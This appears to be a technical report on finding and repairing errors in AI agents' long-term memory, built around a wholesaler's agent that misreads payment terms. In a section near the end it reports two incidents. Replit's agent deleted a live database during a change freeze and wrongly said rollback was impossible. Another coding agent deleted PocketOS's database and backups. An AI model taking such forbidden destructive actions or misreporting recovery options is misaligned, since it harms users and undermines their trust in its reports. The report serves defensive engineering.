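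The outlier score has a similar limit. An entry that contradicts nine of its ten neighbours stands out, but if half the neighbours repeat the error, good and bad entries contradict equally many. Tan and colleagues mention a common rule that flags any score more than two standard deviations above the mean. Suppose, generously, that every bad entry scores 1 and every good one 0, and that a share p of the entries is bad. The mean is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the rule flags the bad entries only if

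1 − p > 2√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p < 1/5.

Even with perfect scores, this rule would therefore stop triggering once a fifth of the memory was bad. That figure may be close to the measured limit partly by coincidence, since the audit ranks entries and doesn't rely on a fixed cut-off. In a second test, with a shopping agent, the audit worked when 15% of the memory was bad and failed at 24%.

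Tan and colleagues tested only planted entries. Consolidation can produce the same situation without an attacker, because it copies a claim into profiles and rules that then agree with it. The important figure is the claim's share of related entries. Entry A and the entries derived from it are a tiny part of the wholesaler's memory but perhaps most of what it holds about this customer's payments.

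### Binary search over saved versions

Saved versions make it possible to search for a bad entry without recognising it by its content. Programmers use Git's bisect command to search this way for the change that introduced a bug. They start with an old version that works and a new one that doesn't, test the version halfway between, and repeat with the half that must contain the change. *BISCEPTER* (2026) explains that testing the midpoint minimises the worst-case number of tests when nothing else is known about the change's location.

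Suppose the wholesaler's versions run from 0, on the evening of 2 March, to 2,400, on 1 July, and entry A arrived with version 8. The operator loads a version, asks the agent for the customer's usual payment terms, and marks the version as bad if the answer is 60 days. Versions 1,200, 600, 300, 150, 75, 37, 18 and 9 are bad, 4, 6 and 7 are good, and 8 is bad. Each test halves the range, so these 12 tests would be enough wherever the first bad version was. With daily snapshots, seven tests would narrow the search to 3 March, and the clerk could then read that day's 21 new lines.

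The question used in a binary search has to match the error. If the operator tests for late reminders, the search may stop at rule C on 1 April, because the agent may not have delayed anything before then. Asking about the payment terms leads to A. This error is worded so plainly that searching the log for "60 days" would be faster. Binary search is more useful when the operator can't tell from the symptom which words to look for.

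Searching the memory's versions for the first bad entry works only if the operator has a request that reproduces the symptom and a way to recognise it. When no script can recognise the symptom, a language model can judge each version, as in *Time Travel* (2025), which applies the idea to program code.

The error must also persist once it has appeared. If it comes and goes, the search still ends at a change from good to bad, but perhaps not the earliest. A memory that declines a little with every rewrite may have no first bad version. The operator can set a pass mark and search for the rewrite that took the memory below it, but that rewrite may have done no more damage than many others.

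The model that shows the symptom must still be available, along with the same search software and settings, because an agent's answer depends on these as well as on its memory. If the provider has retired the model that ran in the spring and its successor handles entry A correctly, every memory version will look good. Connected tools can also interfere, since an agent tested with its March memory may still be able to read today's mailbox.

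Finally, a model may answer the same question differently each time. Programmers have the same trouble with flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version, as *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) defines them. One wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half. If each run has an independent 10% chance of misleading the operator, who goes by the majority, the odds for all 12 verdicts are:

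| Runs per version | Total runs | Chance that all 12 verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 28% |
| 3 | 36 | 71% |
| 5 | 60 | 90% |
| 7 | 84 | 97% |

Asking sixty short questions still takes far less work than testing 2,400 versions five times each. In *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), a study of software energy use, binary search tested 230 versions and a one-by-one check tested 1,932, with 30 runs per version. None of these studies searched an agent's memory, so the method's accuracy there is unknown. It may be sensible to follow the order in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), where an agent first tries to trace a bug directly and uses binary search only if that fails.

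### Human audits and outside records

The search for a slow error starts with a symptom, often one that a person notices. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in a working agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. The tests and checks stopped 87% of known failures from recurring but prevented none of the new ones, and the best detector was a person reading the output. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) reports that some failures in memory software produce no error message, so the symptom may be the only sign of them.

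Nobody seems to have published how long scheduled human audits of agent memory take, but a rough estimate is possible. If comparing an entry with its source takes two minutes, checking all 2,400 would take 80 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take just over three hours and have about a 12% chance of including A, B or C. If 5% of all entries were wrong, the same sample would almost certainly include one of them. Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread errors, where an audit by removal fails, but poorly for finding a rare one. As with approvals, auditors would do better to concentrate on entries that affect payments.

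Software can make some comparisons without a person. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) has an agent query the live system, such as a company database, while it organises its memory. In a test where the data changed over time, this raised the agent's average reward from 20.0 to 22.6 and cut the cost of later tasks from $1.99 to $1.68. Those figures don't include the cost of the extra checking.

A nightly comparison of the payment terms in memory with those in the wholesaler's accounting system would probably have exposed entry A by 4 March. Few safeguards would probably take less work, but this one covers only facts that another system also holds, and that system's record has to be independent. If the agent had permission to update the accounts and had entered the 60-day terms there too, the two records would have matched every night until July.

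## What does restoring an earlier snapshot bring back, and what does it leave unrepaired?

Once the operator knows that entry A first appeared in version 8, the quickest repair is to load version 7. That snapshot is an exact copy of the memory's text on 3 March, and it contains neither A nor anything the agent derived from A. But loading it also removes everything the agent has learned since then, and it changes nothing outside the memory.

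### Asking an agent to go back

ChronoMem, which saves a snapshot at every write, is one of the few systems whose makers have tested how an agent behaves after a rollback. Su and colleagues used two collections of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, and followed the same steps for both:

1. The agent reads the whole history while ChronoMem saves versions of the memory.
2. A user asks in ordinary words to go back, for example to when a certain fact was still true.
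3. ChronoMem picks a version and restores it.
4. The agent answers a question or summarises the history as if it had never seen the later events.

They compared this with three methods that restore nothing. One tells the model to go back but leaves its memory unchanged. Another also puts the entire history into the prompt, and the third uses vector search to find relevant old entries. The table gives F1 scores on LoCoMo, which measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

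| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Instruction and whole history | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| Retrieval alone | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% |
| Restored snapshot | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% |

The gap was wider on MemoryAgentBench's fact-finding questions, where Llama scored 53.8% with a restored snapshot and 35.5% with retrieval alone. Summaries of LoCoMo conversations improved less, from 0.21 to 0.25 on a word-overlap score with a maximum of 1.

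The near-zero scores in the top row probably exaggerate how bad models are at ignoring later events. The same models did far better under the same kind of instruction when they had the whole history, so in the top row they may have lacked the facts. The second row is the fairer comparison, and restoring the snapshot still scored clearly higher.

All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model might be better at ignoring what it has read, which would narrow the gap. Restoration doesn't rely on that ability, because the later entries are no longer in the memory.

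### Choosing the version and restoring it

ChronoMem separates the choice of a version from its restoration, and nearly all the difficulty is in the choice. The software searches its descriptions of past changes twice, once by keyword and once by meaning. It then combines the two rankings:

score(v) = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the positions of version v in the two lists. A version that ranks first in one list and third in the other scores 0.032, while one that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other scores 0.016, so a version that both searches rank highly scores higher than one that only a single search ranks first. Another model then reorders the highest-scoring versions.

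| Result | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| First choice was the right version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Right version was among the top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| Choice was within two versions of the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results tables. In the text, the first two MemoryAgentBench results are higher, at 39.4% and 65.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

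Restoring the chosen version involves no guesswork, but four out of five choices on LoCoMo were wrong. Answers still improved, probably because neighbouring versions contain mostly the same facts, so an agent can often answer correctly from the wrong one. The F1 scores therefore don't show that the agent returned to the right moment. Su and colleagues describe a check for answers that use later facts, but they report no results from it. They also give no scores for runs in which the software received the right version number, which would have separated errors in choosing a version from errors by the model.

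For the wholesaler, whether the restored version is too early or too late matters more than how far off it is. Version 9 still contains entry A, while restoring version 5 loses only two sound writes, so an operator who is unsure should pick the earlier version.

The test requests also deliberately left out dates, session numbers and version numbers. An operator who has already run a binary search knows the version number and doesn't need software to pick one. Everyone else would be safer confirming a version from a short list of dated candidates than letting the software act on its first guess, though on LoCoMo the right version was missing from the top five more than half the time.

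### The price of going back 120 days

Returning to the evening of 2 March discards about 2,400 sound writes, and loading version 7 instead saves only seven of them. In general,

sound writes lost = sound writes per day × discovery delay in days

Restoring a snapshot from before the error discards 20 writes if somebody catches the error the next morning, and 140 if they catch it after a week. At 120 days, the wholesaler would lose 800 sound writes for each of the three bad entries removed.

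The rollback restores older entries that some of the discarded writes had replaced. If a supplier changed its bank account in May, the restored memory contains the old account number with nothing to mark it as outdated. A permission that the wholesaler withdrew in June would be in force again. The rollback removes one mistaken entry but may bring back dozens of outdated ones, some of which could do more harm than a late reminder.

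The agent could reread the spring's emails to relearn much of what it lost. That would take time and model calls, and the agent would also reread the message of 3 March.

### The same mistake a second time

A snapshot of the memory doesn't change how the agent reads, so the same model may well misread that email again.

There is some evidence that restoring a snapshot often leaves the underlying fault in place. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 35, returning the agents to just before the first error was judged to be enough. In 56, the restored agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A language model made these judgements, and each run was a single task, so the proportions are only a rough guide to memory that lasts for months.

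An agent that returns to an earlier state can keep some of what it has since learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its task, restoring both its context and its environment. Before going back, the agent writes a short note about its lessons, such as which assumptions proved false, and the software adds the note to the restored context.

This differs from ChronoMem's test, which aims for the agent to behave as if it didn't know about later events. That is useful for finding out what the agent would have said in March. For a repair, the wholesaler needs the agent to know one thing from after the snapshot, so the operator should add a written correction straight after the restore, before the agent reads any mail.

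### Keeping the later history on a branch

ChronoMem deletes the later versions after a rollback. This is risky because the first version it chooses to restore is usually wrong, and the deletion removes the snapshots needed to undo the mistake. Someone may still be able to rebuild them from the event log, but the rollback procedure has no step for this.

A branch avoids the loss. It is a second line of versions that starts from an old one while the original line stays in storage:

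```
0 ... 7 --- 8 (entry A) ... 2,400    old line, kept
       \
        7a (correction) ...          new line, in use
```

Su and colleagues leave branching to future work, but other systems already have it. *GitHarness* (2026) describes an agent whose saved versions form a graph, so the software can continue from the latest version, return to an earlier one or start a branch. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for database tables, with commands to compare two branches and merge them under stated rules for conflicts.

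Branches also let people test an old state before deciding whether to restore it. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, opens an old state of an application on a temporary branch. The user can try it without affecting the live version, which Replit replaces only if the user chooses to roll back. Similarly, the wholesaler could test a copy of the agent with its March memory while the July memory stayed in use, so testing the wrong version would not affect the live agent.

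A branch can't separate good writes from bad ones. If the operator later merges the old line into the new one, entry A returns along with the 2,400 sound writes, because the merge program treats it as one more addition. The program might flag a conflict if the correction is in the same customer file, but rule C could come back unnoticed if it is in a separate file of reminder rules. Recovering only the sound writes is the task of selective repair.

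### What a snapshot of the memory leaves out

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its stored entries. Pan's *Point-in-Time Restore for Systems That Learn* lists five parts that usually have separate histories: the memory, the search index, the written instructions, the tool settings and the model. Restoring only one of them can produce a combination that never existed before.

The search index is the most direct danger for the wholesaler. ChronoMem restores the memory in a single transaction, but it updates a separate index only afterwards and doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. If the update fails, a search could still return entry A after it has gone from the main store. Changing the embedding model can also cause errors. Two models give the same text different vectors that can't be usefully compared, so an index containing vectors from both returns the wrong entries without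 any error message.

Instructions can also conflict with a restored memory. Suppose that in June someone noticed a few late reminders and told the agent to contact this customer 30 days earlier than its rule required. Together with rule C, that instruction gave the right date. After the rollback, rule C is gone but the instruction remains, so the agent sends reminders 30 days too early. Changes to tools can cause errors too. If the wholesaler renamed its invoice search in May, an entry from March may contain the old name, which no longer works.

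Pan recommends a remedy from data storage. When a database is spread over several disks, engineers put the disks into a consistency group, briefly pause writing to all of them and copy them together. An agent's operator could do the same with the memory, index, instructions and tool settings, but not with the model, which its provider may have retired.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, measured how often saved states are incomplete. They studied checkpoints, which are saved states of a task in progress, in five agent systems. Each system ran the same 347 tasks, for 1,735 runs in total, and the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67.2% of runs, the checkpoint had left out internal state that mattered to the rest of the task and that came back in a different version. The table separates this from a related fault, in which the checkpoint includes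 the necessary parts but they come from different moments:

| System | What a checkpoint mainly saves | Relevant state missing | Parts from different moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow progress | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% |
| Cline | Project files, linked to the task history | 82% | 72% |
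| E2B | The whole sandbox, including running programs | 0% | 0% |

E2B did best because it copies the agent's whole closed environment at the same instant. Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so the agent may remember testing a version of a file that no longer exists. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, which is convenient but can easily create the same mismatch. The tasks were mostly technical ones with files and databases, and we can infer little from the percentages about how often a months-old memory would fail. The results do suggest that copying more of the system at once is worth the extra storage.

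Even a complete copy can mean something different when it is restored later. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the runs, such as "now" and "current state", that tied the saved state to outside circumstances. An instruction to use "the current price list" refers to one list in February and another in July. "The price list of 1 February" takes only a few more words to write and would still refer to the same list after a rollback.

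### Copies held by other agents

Suppose the wholesaler has a second agent that prepares sales offers. On 15 April the reminder agent sent profile B to the sales agent, which stored the 60-day terms in its own memory. Restoring the reminder agent to 2 March doesn't affect that copy. If the two agents exchange notes about customers, the sales agent may soon pass the wrong terms back.

Wu and colleagues use a standard condition from distributed computing to describe such a mismatch. Let H be all the events reflected in the agents' memories, and let a ≺ b mean that event a led to event b. The memories are consistent only if

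b ∈ H and a ≺ b together imply a ∈ H

No memory may contain the result of an event that another memory has lost. Here a is the reminder agent's message of 15 April, and b is the sales agent storing the terms. The rollback breaks this rule because it removes a from the reminder agent's memory but leaves b in the sales agent's.

To restore consistency by rollback alone, the wholesaler would have to return the sales agent to a version from before 15 April. If the sales agent also makes 20 sound writes a day, that would discard another 1,540, for a total of about 3,940. Any agent that received the terms from the sales agent would have to go back too. Engineers call such a chain of forced rollbacks the domino effect. Sending a correction to every agent that received the terms would lose far less, but the operator needs a record of which agents those were. Ding and colleagues say the state that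 operators should be able to repair includes memory shared between users and agents, but a rollback tool for one agent's private memory doesn't change that shared memory.

If all the agents share one memory, there is only one copy to correct, so a rollback removes the error for everyone. It also removes the sound work of agents that had nothing to do with the error. In a survey of agent software, *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Cursor, a coding tool, have complained of a similar problem, in which undoing one agent's changes also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

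### Why a restored agent may pay twice

A rollback can't undo external effects such as the nine late reminders. It also removes the agent's record of everything it has sent or paid since March, so if the agent relies on its memory to decide which invoices still need a reminder, it may send all of the spring's reminders again.

Banks and similar services guard against duplicate payments by ignoring any request whose identifier they have already seen. This works for ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request. Zheng and colleagues point out that a language model composes the request afresh after a restore and may give it a new identifier. In their example, an agent transfers $500 and crashes before saving a record of the transfer. The software restores the agent to the moment before the transfer, and the agent pays again under a new identifier. The recipient ends up with $1,000,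 and the bank's records show two valid payments.

In one test with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small, and the researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems for all of them, including duplicate emails and repeated charges.

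Recording the payment at a different time doesn't solve the problem. If the agent pays first and records it afterwards, a crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment. If it records first, the restored memory may show a payment that was never made. Wu and colleagues built both versions of 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Recording afterwards failed in 90 cases and recording beforehand in 93. Those rates apply only to crashes between the two steps. In their ordinary test tasks, the restored agent had lost track of an external effect in only 2.3% of runs, mainly because few tasks involved outside services. The risk would be higher for an agent that handles invoices all day.

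A better safeguard is to record external effects in a log that the rollback doesn't change. Zheng and colleagues propose software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, another language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as identifiers and times. If the amount and recipient match an earlier payment, the software returns the old confirmation instead of paying again. If the recipient is different, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch.

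They have not built this yet, and the comparison could flag a legitimate payment as a repeat or miss a real one. Two monthly payments of the same amount to the same supplier look much like one payment and its repeat. The wholesaler could avoid some of this guesswork if its software, rather than the model, computed each identifier from the invoice number. A repeated payment would then carry the same identifier as the original. However, the bank would have to keep the identifier for the whole discovery delay, and it may not keep it for 120 days.

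After a rollback, the agent's memory may show a one-time approval as unused although the agent has already acted on it. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of those it has already accepted. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service with such a list rejected every attempt to reuse an approval.

### Undoing an effect with another action

Some external effects can be offset by a further action, such as a refund or a cancellation. Database researchers developed a method for this in the 1980s, called the saga pattern. It divides a long process into steps and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensating action Cᵢ. If step j fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order:

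Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to agents that book a trip. The agents reserve a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne. If the last booking fails, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel and then the flight. The traveller still has to pay any cancellation fees, so the result is close to the original situation but not identical.

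For this to work, the software has to save the details of each booking. Chang and Geng's list includes confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines, and how the bookings depend on one another. An agent's own notes are a poor place to keep these details, because consolidation may drop them and a rollback would remove them. Chang and Geng evaluated the system on planning problems, such as getting a family home in time for dinner, so the results give little idea of how often cancellations would succeed in practice.

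Compensation can also be part of the rollback. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers an agent's local files, running programs and changes to remote services. In the paper's example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report about it. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changed. Planarian therefore saves the old values before each supported database change and writes them back during a rollback. In tests on administration tasks, this kind of state management added 1% to 3% to the time an agent needed.

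Compensation depends on the remote service having a suitable way to undo a change, and many actions, such as emailing a customer, have none. It also becomes harder as time passes. After 120 days, most cancellation deadlines have passed and the traveller is home. A database record may have changed again in the meantime, so restoring its March value could erase a correction a clerk made in May.

The wholesaler can do little to make up for the nine late reminders. It could ask the customer for interest if the contract allows it, but it can't get back the weeks in which it might have had the money. The operator's most useful step is probably to list the affected invoices, check which are still unpaid and chase those by hand.

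### Replit's deleted database

Rollback can work well when the conditions are right, as it did after an incident in July 2025. The technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

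Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin performed a rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune described the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started it himself.

Lemkin had little later work to lose, because an empty database is hard to overlook, and Replit's rollback covered the part of the system that the agent had damaged. The company's documentation at the time, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback discards all later changes, including changes to the database and the conversation with the agent. That page was more reliable than what the agent told Lemkin, who later said to Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. A company could go further by practising a restore before it needs one.

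Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with plans to separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

A later case suggests that the agent must also be unable to delete the backups along with the data. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental software company. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out such a deletion and delays the deletion of backups too.

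Forty-eight hours is enough time to notice a missing database, but not to notice entry A. Replit has longer limits. According to its *Data recovery*, customers can return a live database to any point in the past 7 days on one plan and the past 28 days on two others. That would still be too short for the wholesaler. If its agent kept its memory in such a database, the last copy without entry A would have expired by the end of March, three months before anyone looked for it.

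## Can one bad entry and its consequences be removed while the good entries stay?

Selective repair aims to remove entry A and everything that followed from it, while keeping the 2,400 sound writes that a rollback would discard. If the lineage is complete, a clerk at the wholesaler could probably do this in an afternoon. In experiments, deleting the bad entry is usually easy. Repairs more often fail because they also remove good entries or because the error comes back later.

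### Repairing the wholesaler's memory

Suppose the agent's software saved each entry's parents and linked every action to the entries it was based on. On 1 July the operator could start at A and follow the links forward to profile B, rule C, the nine late reminders and the sales agent's copy of B.

The operator first takes A, B and C out of use so that the agent can't act on them during the repair. The next step is to check which parts have support that doesn't come from A:

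| Item | Rests on | Support apart from A | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | Email of 3 March | None, as the email covers one order | Replace with a corrected entry |
| Payment terms in B | A | None | Copy from the corrected entry |
| Address in B | The address entry | The address entry | Keep |
| Rule C | Payment terms in B | None | Withdraw, so the usual reminder rule applies |
| Sales agent's copy | B | Only for the address | Send the corrected profile |
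| Nine late reminders | C | Not applicable | List the invoices and chase any unpaid ones |

The operator has to write the corrected entry ("60 days on the order of 3 March only; all other orders 30 days") before having the agent write a new profile, because the agent works from that entry and the address entry. The new profile then needs to be checked against both entries, because the model could drop "on the order of 3 March only" just as it dropped "for one order" in March.

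Rule C delayed the reminders for those nine invoices, so the customer may well have paid them after about 60 days. The payment history therefore can't justify the rule, even though it looks like independent evidence for 60-day terms. The operator can discover this by following the link from each reminder to C.

The lineage can also miss a consequence of A. If someone compensated for rule C in June by telling the agent to contact this customer 30 days earlier, no link connects that instruction to A. The operator would have to find it by searching for everything that mentions the customer.

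By the end, the operator has replaced two entries, withdrawn a third, cancelled an instruction and sent one correction. All 2,400 good writes are still there.

### Correcting a fact doesn't correct its consequences

It would be easier if the operator could correct only A and leave the agent to work out that B and C must change too. In tests, memory systems almost never do this. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 artificial histories, each about a person's life or a software project. In its Cascade questions, the user has said which medicine to take if a health condition changes, and later reports that the condition has changed. The system should then name the new medicine. In Absence questions, nothing in the history supplies a new value, so the system should answer that the old one is no longer certain.

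Six memory systems, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 3% on Cascade questions and 1% on Absence questions. Most had stored both the rule and the change. In a case that Jung and colleagues traced in detail, four systems failed to retrieve the change, and in the other two the model had the change in its context but still gave the old value.

The best result came from a plain notes file maintained by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. On 20 of the histories, it scored 32% on Cascade questions and 59% on Absence questions. Opus wrote down what each fact depended on, and when something changed, it looked for those notes and updated the facts that depended on it. This cost $4.54 per history, about 70 times as much as with the small model, and accuracy at repeating stored facts word for word fell from 95% to 60%. In Mem0 and Graphiti, Opus still scored close to zero, because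 both break conversations into short facts and lose the wording that states the dependencies. Newer models may do better, but they will have the same trouble if the memory discards the dependencies before they can use them.

Ordinary database software doesn't fill this gap. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out that Zep can mark a project's old deadline as no longer valid but doesn't recheck the meetings and team assignments that relied on it.

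Replacing the changed fact itself is a more tractable problem. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each entry a key that identifies what it is about, such as this customer's payment terms. The software counts the observations under that key that agree with the entry (s) and those that contradict it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry still holds as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

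It revokes the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. If one observation supported entry A and four contradicted it, q would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and A would be revoked. A second rule reacts faster when most of the recent observations contradict the entry. A revoked entry moves to an archive that auditors can read but ordinary searches skip.

Rule C is about reminders and would have a different key, so revoking A would leave C in force. In a simulation where the right action switched partway through, this method succeeded 95.0% of the time after the switch. An agent that kept every entry active succeeded 21.0% of the time, and one with no memory 30.9%, so keeping outdated entries active was worse than having no memory. The results were nearly the same when the tasks used real files. However, fixed programs rather than language models made the decisions in these tests,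 and the keys followed a preset format. Zhou and colleagues found that questions that chain several facts together were still a problem.

### Finding dependents that nobody recorded

If the software never recorded an entry's parents, a language model can try to work them out from the text. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called StateGraph that does this. It looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, such as two entries about the same customer or a pair in which one entry contains a word like "because". For each pair, it asks a model whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and nothing else changed.

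In the wholesaler example, the question separates the correct half of B from the wrong half. If the customer doesn't have 60-day terms, the terms in the profile are wrong and rule C has no basis, but the address is still right. StateGraph calls dependence strict if the second entry can't stand without the first, and weak if the first only contributes to the second or the second already has other support.

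When an entry fails, StateGraph withdraws a strict dependent only if it finds no other current support for that dependent. Support that itself depends on the failed entry doesn't count. StateGraph labels a weak dependent "uncertain" if it has no other support. Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system worked in a similar way, but it was given the justifications, while StateGraph has to recover them from conversation.

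StateGraph's developers tested it on 50 cases, using a score that combines how many affected entries a system finds and how many of its findings are right. StateGraph beat their own version of the prototype by Chao and colleagues by 6.9 points when the affected entry was one step from the change, and by 26.0 points at three or more steps. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, against 90,600 for their version of the prototype. The size of the lead is uncertain because the test set is small and the developers wrote it themselves. But a wider lead at greater distances makes sense, since a rule like C shares few words with the email behind it.

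### Withdrawing everything first

Three entries are few enough to check by hand. But if every affected entry had contributed to one new entry each month, there would be 16 by July and more than 4,000 after a year. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe an automatic procedure for repairs of that size:

1. The software follows the lineage graph from the bad entry and withdraws every entry it reaches, so the agent can't retrieve any of them.
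2. It works out how to rebuild each withdrawn descendant from sources that are still valid. It recalculates stored results and has a model rewrite summaries and procedures. If too little valid material is left, the entry stays out.
3. It chooses which of the possible rebuilds are worth their cost.
4. It rebuilds the chosen entries, starting with those that others need, and tests each one. An entry returns to use only if it passes and every rebuilt entry it relies on has passed too.

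Withdrawing the affected entries first leaves the agent without the customer's correct address until the new profile is ready. When Zhao and colleagues skipped this step, the repair took about half the time, but the agent could use every affected entry in the meantime.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the software rebuilds entry i and 0 if it doesn't. If wᵢ is the entry's value, cᵢ its cost and λ the weight given to cost, the software maximises

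Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever entry i needs entry j

The condition rules out rebuilding an entry without the entries it needs. Suppose rebuilding profile B has a net value of −1, because the effort outweighs the profile's value on its own. Rebuilding delivery plan E, which uses the address in B, has a net value of +2. E can't be rebuilt without B, so the best choice is to rebuild both, for a total of +1, rather than neither, for 0. A program that judged each entry separately could reject B and so lose E as well.

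With thousands of entries there are too many combinations to try, but the software can turn the problem into a minimum cut, which computers solve quickly. It draws a network with a start and an end. It links the start to each entry with a positive net value, and links each entry with a negative one to the end. Each of these links has a weight equal to the size of the entry's net value. The software also draws an uncuttable link from each entry to every entry it needs. Then it finds the set of links with the smallest total weight that it can cut to leave no path from the start to the end. The entries that can still be reached from the start are the ones to rebuild.

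In the example there is only one path:

```
start --2--> E --uncuttable--> B --1--> end
```

The minimum cut removes only the last link, at a cost of 1, and leaves both E and B connected to the start, so the software rebuilds both. Subtracting that cost from the possible gain of 2 leaves the net value of +1. Zhao and colleagues prove that this method always finds the best selection for given values, costs and λ. Somebody still has to choose those numbers, and a firm budget limit would make the problem much harder to solve.

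They tested the procedure on records from two benchmarks, ToolBench for agents that call software tools and MemoryArena for long tasks that rely on memory. In each test a source was deleted or corrected, or a tool that the agent used had changed. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design if the lineage is complete. The table gives the share of potentially rebuildable entries that came back into use:

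| Records and event | MemoRepair | Attempting every possible rebuild | MemoRepair's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, source deleted | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, source corrected | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool changed | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, source deleted | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, source corrected | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool changed | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

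The minimum cut achieved more than 90% of the possible recovery with 57% to 76% of the effort. But fairly little could be recovered. More than half of the entries never came back after a correction, and far more were lost after a deletion. The procedure is very good at stopping the use of bad entries but much less good at restoring what was sound in them. Corrections did better than deletions in both sets of records, which is another reason for the wholesaler to replace A instead of just deleting it.

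The guarantee also depends heavily on complete lineage. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8% in use. A missing link can hide everything beyond it. If p is the share of missing links, the four results they give are all close to

1 − (1 − p)¹⁹

We would expect this pattern if finding an affected entry typically depended on about 19 links. The wholesaler's chain has only two links from A to C, so with 1% of links missing, the chance of overlooking C would be about 2%. Long chains are much more likely to have a missing link, and language models make it hard to record every parent correctly.

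Rebuilt entries also need to be checked. A format check alone passed 88.6% of faulty rebuilds, a task-performance check alone passed 29.8%, and the two together passed none. Both checks could still miss a profile that is well formed and useful but wrong about one customer, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a rebuilt entry can pass every check and still be incorrect.

Repairing the memory isn't enough when an agent also trains part of its model on past experience, as some do. In one test of this case, MemoRepair stopped all use of outdated stored entries, but the model suppressed only 12.5% of the material it was supposed to forget. Adding a method that retrains the model raised that share to 86.4%.

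### Redoing the work that used the bad entry

MemoRepair cleans the memory but doesn't redo the task in which the agent used it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does both. Given the record of a failed task and a list of the faulty entries, the software deletes those entries, traces what depended on them, keeps whatever has other support, and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

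One of their test cases resembles the wholesaler's. An agent had correctly stored a refund window of 30 days, but an updated summary changed it to 45. The software traced the new figure to the step that had rewritten the summary and found 21 affected items, five of them memory entries and the rest steps in the agent's work. It reran the rewriting step and the steps that had produced the answer, and kept four related entries that had other support. The agent then gave the correct refund window.

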